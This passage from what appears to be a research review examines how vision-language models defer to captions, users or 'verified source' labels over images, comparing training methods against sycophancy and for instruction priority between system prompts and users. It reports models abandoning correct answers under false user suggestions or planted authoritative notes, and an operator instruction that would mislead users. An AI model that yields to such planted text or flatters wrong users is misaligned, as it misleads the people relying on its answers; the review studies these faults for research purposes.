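Training on more examples further reduced deference to text. The ratio with contradictory text fell from 58% to 25%, while the ratio with matching text stayed roughly steady.

When the researchers also left out the text-only examples, models could reject text indiscriminately, including text that would have helped. This loosely fits the text-volume claim, since less text-only data went with less trust in text. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text-only data, because the researchers kept the total number of examples constant by adding more of the other kinds. If they increased the remaining four kinds equally, the number of conflicting pairs rose from 200 to 250.

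### Models that reject corrections

Unlike a passage, a user can reply to the model, and a user who disagrees with it is sometimes right. *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* measures how learning to resist wrong corrections affects a model's response to right ones. Its test uses yes-or-no questions from MME, a general benchmark for multimodal models. The user either tentatively suggests an answer along with the question or objects after the model has answered.

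The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones when the user is wrong. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it changes to right ones when the user is right. A good model would have a low sycophancy rate and a high correction rate.

The researchers first used plain supervised training, pairing prompts that contained misleading suggestions with truthful responses. They then compared it with Sycophantic Reflective Tuning, which trains the model to describe the image in words, consider whether the user's suggestion is misleading or corrective, and then give a conclusion. For this training, they collected 30,000 examples from existing image-question datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to write the users' misleading and corrective opinions and the reasoning.

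| Model | Further training | Correction rate (%) | Sycophancy rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 34.39 | 13.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Plain | 6.18 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Reflective | 28.86 | 3.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 41.73 | 19.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Plain | 2.17 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Reflective | 25.20 | 6.61 |

Plain training nearly eliminated sycophancy, but the models also stopped accepting most corrections. For Qwen2-VL-7B, 8,000 examples were enough to bring the sycophancy rate down to 0.46% and the correction rate down to 2.55%. Both models also scored lower on questions where the user offered no opinion.

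This is unsurprising, because a model trained only on wrong user suggestions can do perfectly by ignoring them, just as one trained only on correct captions can do well by trusting them. Deng and colleagues avoided the extreme version of this problem by including examples where the text matched the image.

The paper concludes that plain training made the models less likely to change their answers without making them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Its figures support only the first claim. Before training, Qwen2-VL-7B's odds of accepting a true correction were 3.5 times its odds of accepting a false one. That ratio rose to about 12 after plain training and about 11 after reflective training. So plain training may have made the model less likely to change an answer while leaving it at least as selective. These odds are only suggestive, because a rate of 0.55% rests on few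 cases, and a model probably gives up its wrong answers more easily anyway because it is less sure of them.

Reflective training kept most of the original correction rate for Qwen2-VL-7B and well over half for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The reflection step seems to matter. When the researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B to describe the image and conclude without reflecting, its correction rate was only 10.22% and its sycophancy rate was 1.56%. When they prompted the original model to follow the steps without any training, it changed its answers far too often, with a correction rate of 60.04% and a sycophancy rate of 35.10%. Answering 1,200 questions took 7 minutes 39 seconds with the written reasoning and 2 minutes 9 seconds without it.

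An earlier comparison in the same paper led to the idea of describing the image first. When the researchers replaced images with written descriptions that contained the answer, models changed their answers less often under pressure. Qwen2-VL-7B changed 8.68% of its answers with images and 2.08% with descriptions, while GPT-4o changed 12.36% with images and 7.5% with descriptions. The remedy uses this effect by turning what the model perceives into text, which it is less likely to abandon, though a mistake in the description would presumably become harder to correct.

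### Training against one source can strengthen the other

Lee and colleagues did the opposite, training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop following misleading images. Their images show written passages, so the results may not apply to photographs. In the test, a typed passage and a pictured one support different false answers to a question the model has already answered correctly from memory.

Let $F_I$ be the share of cases in which the model gives the pictured passage's answer in all three attempts, and $F_T$ the same for the typed passage. The measure of preference is

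$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}.$$

A score of 0 means the model follows the picture and the typed text equally often, and a score of 50 means it follows the picture three times as often. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever passage came last, so its score was strongly positive when the picture came last and strongly negative when the typed text did.

One of the methods was DPO, using 1,834 pairs of responses. Each prompt contained a question and a pictured false passage. The preferred response $y^+$ was the true answer and the rejected response $y^-$ was the passage's answer. For a prompt $x$, the loss is

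$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$, here 0.1, sets the scale. The loss falls when the true answer gains probability relative to the picture's answer.

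The other method was ordinary supervised training on 2,620 examples. Of these, 1,834 also paired a question with a false passage shown as an image, and 786 paired an image with a typed claim that contradicted it. The two methods' starting scores differ slightly because the researchers evaluated them separately.

| Method | Picture last, before | Picture last, after | Typed text last, before | Typed text last, after |
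|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 73.82 | 52.04 | −68.97 | −67.07 |
| DPO | 68.47 | 65.57 | −68.89 | −88.08 |

DPO slightly reduced the model's tendency to follow the picture when the picture came last, but greatly increased its tendency to follow the typed text when the text came last. In the second case, the model went from following the typed passage about 5 times as often as the pictured one to following it about 16 times as often. The average over both orders would, by itself, look like a modest success, because the rate of following the picture fell from 41.11% to 38.15%.

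A likely reason is that the preference pairs contained no competing typed passage. The model could lower its loss by giving less weight to pictured text in general, and training did not penalize it for giving more weight to typed text. Lee and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they steered the model's hidden states towards text.

Supervised training did better and increased neither imbalance. When a single picture was the only evidence, the trained model followed misleading pictures less often (83.26%, down from 92.89%) and reliable ones slightly more often (83.93%, up from 80.36%). But when typed text came last, it still dominated almost as much as before.

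This comparison doesn't show that DPO is worse for this purpose, because the supervised set included direct contradictions between image and text, which the DPO set lacked, and supervised training used twice the learning rate. A fairer test would add preference pairs in which the typed passage is the false one. The order effect is also a reason for caution about Deng and colleagues' results, because their figures for the fine-tuned models don't separate the two orders.

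### Rewarding correct answers about images

Unlike these methods, *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for working out the answer in its own way, with no false captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four harder questions for each of 540 images. Three build on an existing question about the image, and the fourth is based on the image alone. Without the images, six open models answered only about 1 to 9% of the questions correctly, so the answers are hard to guess from the wording.

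They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model answer each question several times and compares the results. If answer $i$ in a group earns reward $r_i$, its advantage in the standard method is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The correct answers then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If the question can't be answered from its wording, answers that use the image should be right more often, so training should favour them.

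Singla and colleagues trained a separate LoRA correction for each type of question on 440 images and tested it on the other 100. They kept the image encoder frozen.

| Type of question | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from an existing question | 22.2 | 39.3 |
| Built from simpler questions about the image | 26.1 | 49.4 |
| Built from an existing question and a series of follow-up questions | 34.0 | 60.7 |
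| Written from the image alone | 21.5 | 39.3 |

They also tested the models on 200 questions from other sources, together with a 40-item probe for reliance on what the text makes likely. The original model scored 40.9%, the version trained on rewritten questions scored 58.4%, and the other three scored between 48.6% and 52.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gain, but with so few questions it could more easily explain the smallest, which was under 8 points.

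The reward covered formatting as well as correctness, and Singla and colleagues acknowledge that better formatting may explain part of the gain on the original question types. They treat the results from other sources as free of this problem, which is too generous. A model that has learned to finish with a clearly marked answer could do the same on new questions, and the researchers scored both sets with the same procedure.

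None of this training or testing involves text that contradicts the image, which is a bigger limitation for studying whether models defer to text. A model could improve on questions that need the image by reasoning better about it, yet respond to false captions as it did before. Low accuracy on hard questions also doesn't show that a model guessed from their wording, since it may have used the image but misinterpreted it. Testing the trained models on false captions would show whether the improvement extends to cases where text and image disagree.

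### From a working remedy to a cause

Deng and colleagues' training raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with contradictory text from 28.69% to 71.25%, while its accuracy on the image alone fell slightly. The original model must therefore already have been able to extract from the image most of the answers it had been getting wrong. Its tendency to follow the text was also easy to change, since 1,000 examples, including 200 conflicting pairs, were enough. By comparison, LLaVA-1.5's tuning set contains 665,000 examples.

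The result also counts against the claim that instruction tuning always makes models trust text over what they perceive. The remedy is itself instruction tuning, with the same kind of prompts and responses, and it made the models defer less. Plain training in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* went further and made models ignore users who were right. The effect of instruction tuning therefore depends heavily on what the examples contain.

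Training on conflicting pairs removed the habit, but this does not show that a lack of such pairs caused it, because the training would probably reduce text deference whatever the cause. If the habit came from the volume of text in pretraining, or from preference training that rewarded agreement, 200 examples of rejecting false text would still teach the model to reject it.

Such a success is only weak evidence for the agreeing-pairs claim, because the remedy would probably have worked even if missing conflicts were not the cause. As a rough illustration, suppose it had a 95% chance of working if missing conflicts were the cause and an 80% chance if something else was. Someone who began by thinking both equally likely should end up about 54% confident that missing conflicts were the cause. A failure would have been more informative, since it would have lowered that confidence to 20%.

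Remedies that act on different parts of the system also have some success. *Language Bias in LVLMs* adds terms to the training loss that discourage the model from improving its predictions through text alone. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) changes the image features before they reach the language model, removing the directions along which they vary most, which the researchers regard as carrying a bias towards text. This reduced invented content both when applied only at test time and when built into fine-tuning. Lee and Hwang's selection by visual information gain reduced the damage from false captions without adding any conflicting pairs. Because at least four different remedies have had some success, the success of any one of them doesn't establish what causes the fault.

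Lee and colleagues found an even clearer case in which an effective intervention doesn't reveal the original cause. They changed only how Qwen2.5-VL prepares an image, making it divide the picture into views in the way LLaVA does. On one set of single passages, its score moved from 9.71 in favour of pictures to 37.23 in favour of typed text, close to LLaVA's own 34.92. No parameter changed. Yet the reverse exchange moved LLaVA's score by only 4 points, so preprocessing can't be the whole reason for LLaVA's preference. (The new views may also have made the pictured text harder to read.)

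The most useful control missing from Deng and colleagues' experiment is training only on pairs where the text and image agree. It would use the same starting model, number of examples and LoRA settings, but replace the 200 contradictory passages with ones that match the images. Without this control, some of the improvement could come from further practice with questions that include a passage, or from more training on VQAv2.

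If accuracy with contradictory text stayed near 29%, the conflicting pairs would have caused the improvement. If it rose to 60%, most of the improvement would have come from something else in the training. If it fell below 29%, the agreeing pairs would have made the model defer more to text, as the agreeing-pairs claim describes. Runs with 0, 50, 100 and 200 conflicting pairs could also show how many are needed.

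Even this control would start from a model that already defers to text, so it would show how agreeing and conflicting pairs affect an existing tendency. To test where the tendency came from, researchers could take a model from before visual instruction tuning and tune two copies on equal amounts of data, adding conflicting pairs to one and agreeing pairs to the other. If both copies ended up deferring equally to false captions, that would be strong evidence against the agreeing-pairs claim. If only the copy tuned without conflicting pairs deferred to them, that would directly support the claim, at least for that stage of training.

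## Training models to follow the source the user or operator names

Training a model to trust images more helps when a caption is false, but Deng and colleagues' fine-tuning also made models benefit less from true captions. This training would be the wrong correction in some cases, because the small models Dassen and colleagues tested favour text on some benchmarks and images on others. An alternative is to train the model to follow whichever source the user names. A user can then ask either what a photograph shows or what its caption claims.

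A related problem arises when instructions conflict. A company that builds a product on a model (the operator) writes standing instructions in a system prompt, and usually wants the model to follow them over a user's conflicting request.

### Testing whether an answer follows the named source

Suppose an image shows a purple frog, the caption says it is green, and the user asks the model to answer from the image. "Purple" is correct, but the model could have guessed it, so Dassen and colleagues edit one source at a time and ask again. If they turn the frog in the image orange, the answer should change to "orange". If they instead change the caption to "blue", the answer should still be "purple". FLIP is the share of cases in which the model is right both before and after an edit to the requested source, and STAY is the same measure for edits to the other source.

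Let $C$ be the original input, in which the requested source supports the answer $v$. Let $C'_s$ be the input after an edit to the requested source, which now supports $v'$, and $C'_u$ the input after an edit to the other source. With $\hat y$ for the model's answer,

$$\text{FLIP} = \Pr[\hat y(C) = v \text{ and } \hat y(C'_s) = v'], \qquad \text{STAY} = \Pr[\hat y(C) = v \text{ and } \hat y(C'_u) = v].$$

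Neither score can exceed accuracy, because both require the original answer to be right. The two sources also continue to disagree after every edit. If an edit turned the purple frog green instead of orange, a model that had switched to the caption would also answer "green", and the test would not detect the mistake.

Accuracy can make a model look more controllable than it is. When Gemma-3-4B was asked in plain English to answer from the image, it got 47 of 140 COCO-CF items right (33.6% accuracy). Only 21 of those answers followed the image when it was edited (FLIP, 15.0% of all items), and only 36 stayed the same when the caption was edited (STAY, 25.7%).

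The 11 answers lost after the caption edit are the clearest sign of the caption's influence, because the image stayed the same. The 26 lost after the image edit are harder to interpret, since the new image may have been harder to recognise. Luck also affects the scores, since guessing among four answers would give 25% accuracy but only about 6% FLIP.

Across three models and four benchmarks, 16 to 60% of initially correct answers no longer matched the image after it was edited. The models did better when asked to answer from the text, failing on at most a quarter of those requests.

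### Two new words

To improve on plain requests, Dassen and colleagues use a method from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). The method adds a new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents the word. In one case, Hewitt and colleagues put the new word in the request "Give me a ___ answer" and trained on one-sentence responses. Gemma-3-4B's answers had averaged 42.9 sentences, and the new word closed 98% of the gap between that average and the length of the training responses.

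Dassen and colleagues train one word that means "answer from the image" and another that means "answer from the text". Ordinary supervised training would treat the purple frog and the orange frog as separate examples, so they add a loss that compares the two. Let $p_s(y \mid C)$ be the probability of answer $y$ when the prompt requests source $s$. They measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much the old answer loses and how much the new one gains after the edit:

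$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = \log \frac{p_s(v \mid C)}{p_s(v \mid C'_s)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{new}} = \log \frac{p_s(v' \mid C'_s)}{p_s(v' \mid C)}.$$

The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(\gamma \Delta_{\text{old}}) - \log \sigma(\gamma \Delta_{\text{new}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and $\gamma$ is set to 0.1. It falls as "purple" becomes less likely and "orange" more likely after the frog changes colour.

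A low loss doesn't guarantee a successful FLIP. Suppose the model gives "purple" 60%, "green" 35% and "orange" 2% before the edit, and "purple" 10%, "green" 60% and "orange" 25% after it. Then $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is about 1.8 and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ about 2.5, so both probabilities have moved in the right direction, but the model now answers "green" instead of "orange". The loss also has no term for edits to the other source, so it doesn't train STAY directly.

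The table averages results over the three models and four benchmarks. Prompt tuning also trains a single vector, but places it at the start of the prompt instead of using it as a word. LoRA trains a separate set of corrections for each source, so changing the source requires switching corrections. The held-out column covers values absent from training, such as new colours or objects.

| Method | Image request, accuracy (%) | Image request, FLIP (%) | Image request, STAY (%) | Image request, FLIP on held-out values (%) | Text request, FLIP (%) |
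|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 39.8 | 20.8 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.2 |
| Plain English request | 55.5 | 36.7 | 45.5 | 40.1 | 78.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 74.2 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 96.8 |
| Learned words | 80.0 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 65.7 | 91.7 |
| LoRA | 91.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 70.6 | 99.9 |

The learned words do much better than plain requests, and the pair has at most 5,120 trained parameters. LoRA does better still, but trains 22 to 60 million parameters. The learned words' small lead over prompt tuning comes mostly from one failure, where Gemma-3-4B had 5% accuracy on COCO-CF after prompt tuning. Without that model and benchmark, the two methods' average FLIP for image requests is almost equal, at 69.0% and 68.6%. The benefit seems to come from training a vector for the purpose rather than from making it a word.

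The evidence for the paired loss is mixed. On Ground-CF, it raised Qwen3.5-4B's image FLIP from 66.6% with ordinary training to 78.9%, but lowered Qwen3.5-2B's from 77.8% to 75.4%. As a control, two models were also trained on the edited examples without the loss that links them. On held-out values, the paired loss beat this control by 6.5 points for Gemma-3-4B and 3.1 for Qwen3.5-2B, so the comparison within each pair can help beyond the effect of extra data. Training STAY directly as well was risky, since it cut Qwen3.5-4B's FLIP for text requests from 100% to 51.2%.

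The models could use the words but not explain them. When Dassen and colleagues asked which source each word referred to, Gemma-3-4B was right half the time, no better than guessing. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with their word for one-sentence answers. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking in ordinary English for "a lack answer" shortened its responses to 15.8 sentences on average.

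### New values and news video

With the learned words, FLIP for image requests barely changed on held-out values, while with LoRA it fell by more than 9 points. But plain requests, which involve no training, scored higher on the held-out items, so those items were probably a little easier. The learned words' lead over plain requests shrank from about 30 points to 26. On Ground-CF, where certain colours, shapes, numbers and a spatial relation were held out, FLIP with the learned words fell from 72.5% to 60.8%.

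News video was much harder. Dassen and colleagues trained new versions of the learned words for this task, with five vectors each, and tested them on 173 pairs of frames from 22 videos. The two frames in a pair support different answers to the same question, and the model chooses between those answers. Guessing would give a FLIP of 25%. The learned words reached 10.4% on Gemma-3-4B, 20.2% on Qwen3.5-4B and 14.5% on Qwen3.5-2B. LoRA reached 19.1%, 37.6% and 35.3% on the same three models.

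A model that gives the same answer to both frames gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on accuracy but 0% on FLIP, which is below guessing. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy with the learned words was 53.7%. Together with its FLIP score, this implies that it gave the same answer to both frames in about 87% of pairs.

Part of the difficulty in following a request to use the image was finding the relevant detail in it. When the researchers cropped each frame around a region that people had marked as relevant, FLIP with the learned words rose to 22.0%, 48.6% and 29.5%.

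### Plain requests to larger models

Larger models may need less special training to follow the named source. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, paired images with unrelated captions and asked 11 open models in plain English what the image or the caption contained. They measured selectivity, the share of valid answers that report the requested source minus the share that report the other. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B came close to the maximum of 1, while many smaller models often reported the wrong source.

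This task is easier than Dassen and colleagues' benchmarks because the captions describe entirely different scenes and the model only has to say what one source contains. It also doesn't test whether answers follow edits. Together, the two results suggest that larger models understand the request, but not that they would score well on FLIP.

The word a request uses for the source also matters. Hua and colleagues removed the markers in the prompt that label the image and the caption. Three of the best models could still report the image, but fell to around chance on the caption. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hardly needed the marker when the request called the caption "text", but depended on it heavily when the request called the caption a "document". A prompt contains several pieces of text, and a short sentence isn't recognizable as a document without a label.

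### Giving one instruction priority over another

When instructions conflict, a model needs a rule for whose to follow. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built VerIH, a text-only training set in which the system prompt outranks the user. For half of the 7,192 examples, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite the user's request to conflict with the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. A model could satisfy both until Claude added to the user's request that the answer should avoid any special formatting.

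The right response still plans the meal, but highlights eight sections. A simple program can check the highlighting in both versions, because the system prompt's requirement applies to both. The program doesn't check whether the meal plan is good.

*Seeing Through Conflicts* extends VerIH to vision-language models. The researchers converted each user request into an image of plain black text and kept the system prompt as text. They compared three training sets of equal size, in which the user requests were all text, all images, or half of each. They trained Qwen3-VL models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Singla and colleagues used. An answer earned a reward only if it passed the program's check and included the written reasoning. The system prompt included a hint that the system prompt takes precedence and that instructions in images count as the user's.

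The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's results on IHEval, a test of instruction priority in which both instructions are typed, and on MMLU.

| Version | IHEval, no conflict (%) | IHEval, conflict (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.81 | 34.19 | 82.57 |
| Hint only | 68.34 | 49.30 | 81.48 |
| Typed requests | 86.70 | 68.83 | 76.04 |
| Pictured requests | 75.80 | 60.69 | 82.62 |
| Mixed | 88.34 | 68.10 | 79.07 |

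Mixed training raised accuracy on conflicts from 34.19% to 68.10%, but the hint alone provided 15 of the 34 points gained. Mixed training scored about 19 points higher than the hint alone on conflicts and 20 points higher where there was no conflict. Much of the improvement could therefore come from the model getting better at meeting formatting requirements in general, rather than at following priority. The original text-only study gives clearer evidence about priority, because training raised Qwen3-8B's score by 17 points over the hint on conflicts but by less than 1 point without them.

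Typed training did about as well as mixed training on conflicts but lowered MMLU scores by 6.5 points, compared with 3.5 for mixed training. Training on pictured requests left MMLU scores intact but helped less with conflicts. The MMLU loss doesn't seem to reflect a general decline, since the mixed model matched the original on a set of mathematics problems and did better on two tests of instruction-following. Typed training doesn't always cause this loss either, since typed VerIH training left Qwen3-8B's MMLU score almost unchanged.

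In the pictured set, the system prompt is always typed and the user's request is always in the picture, so a model could pass by obeying typed text, which the models in *Render Before Reading* already tended to do. That shortcut doesn't help on IHEval, where both instructions are typed, yet the model trained on pictured requests still gained 11 points over the hint alone on conflicts. It had learned something that didn't depend on the channel, which could be about priority or about meeting requirements.

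In safety tests that split a harmful request between the image and the text, all three kinds of training made the models less likely to comply. Mixed training worked best for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, but the differences were not statistically significant for the 8B model. The models still failed in some cases where their written reasoning had correctly identified the conflict.

These tests include the kind of control that Deng and colleagues' experiment lacked. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-VL-4B only on pictured requests that agreed with the system prompt. It complied with the split requests about three times as often as the version trained on the full pictured set, which included conflicts. As the two-source example would predict, agreeing examples weren't enough to teach the model which instruction should prevail. But they didn't make it more compliant on this test than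 the system prompt alone had, so the result doesn't suggest that agreeing examples cause the problem. The evidence also concerns commands, not captions, and relies on an automated judge that agreed with people on 80 of 100 responses.

A stronger model may need only a clear request, as with naming a source. Zheng and colleagues found that the hint raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy on conflicts from 71.08% to 90.96%, and that training added only 1.5 points more.

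### Authority to command and reliability as evidence

VerIH teaches a model which instructions to obey, but not which statements to believe. Real system prompts often contain both instructions and factual claims. For example, the operator of a wildlife website might write, "Reply in one sentence. Every frog on this site is green." A user uploads a photo of a purple frog and asks what colour it is. The operator has the authority to limit the reply to one sentence, but the claim about frogs is evidence, and is only as reliable as the operator's knowledge of the frogs. A good reply would say in one sentence that the frog is purple.

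The hint in *Seeing Through Conflicts* blurs this distinction by giving the system prompt precedence in any conflict, so a model might take it to mean that the frog is green. Training on such a rule could make a model more likely to believe false statements in the system prompt, but the researchers didn't test for this.

An operator could also turn the claim into a command by writing "Call every frog green." The instruction has authority, but obeying it would mislead the user. A priority order can't resolve this by itself, because it doesn't settle what operators may have a model tell people.

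Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, show that an authoritative label can change models' answers even when the prompt contains no command to obey. They asked eight language models text-only trivia questions and added a note saying that a wrong answer was correct "According to the verified source". In seven of the models, the note changed between 45 and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In every open model, a tentative suggestion of the same wrong answer had less effect than the "verified" version.

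Believing a verified source is often sensible, and these figures cover only cases where the note was wrong, so they don't show that the models trust such sources too much on average. But "verified" was only a word in the prompt, and anyone who can add text to a prompt can write it.

A model's ability to resist a wrong user also seems partly separate from its ability to resist a wrong source. Kumar and Chopra compared the verified source with a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. When they removed a direction associated with the source's endorsement from Qwen3.5-27B's activations, agreement with the source fell by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with the user fell by 16.8. Removing the direction for the user's endorsement lowered agreement with the user by 41.6 points and with the source by 10.8. Training against sycophancy may therefore leave a model just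 as ready to accept a false caption with an official label.

Naming a source doesn't make it reliable. If a user asks for an answer from a caption that calls a purple frog green, it might be more helpful to say "green" and add that the frog in the photograph is purple. Dassen and colleagues' test can't score that answer higher, because the model only chooses from a fixed list. If the user just asks what colour the frog is, the model has no named source to follow and must judge whether the image or the caption is more likely to be right.
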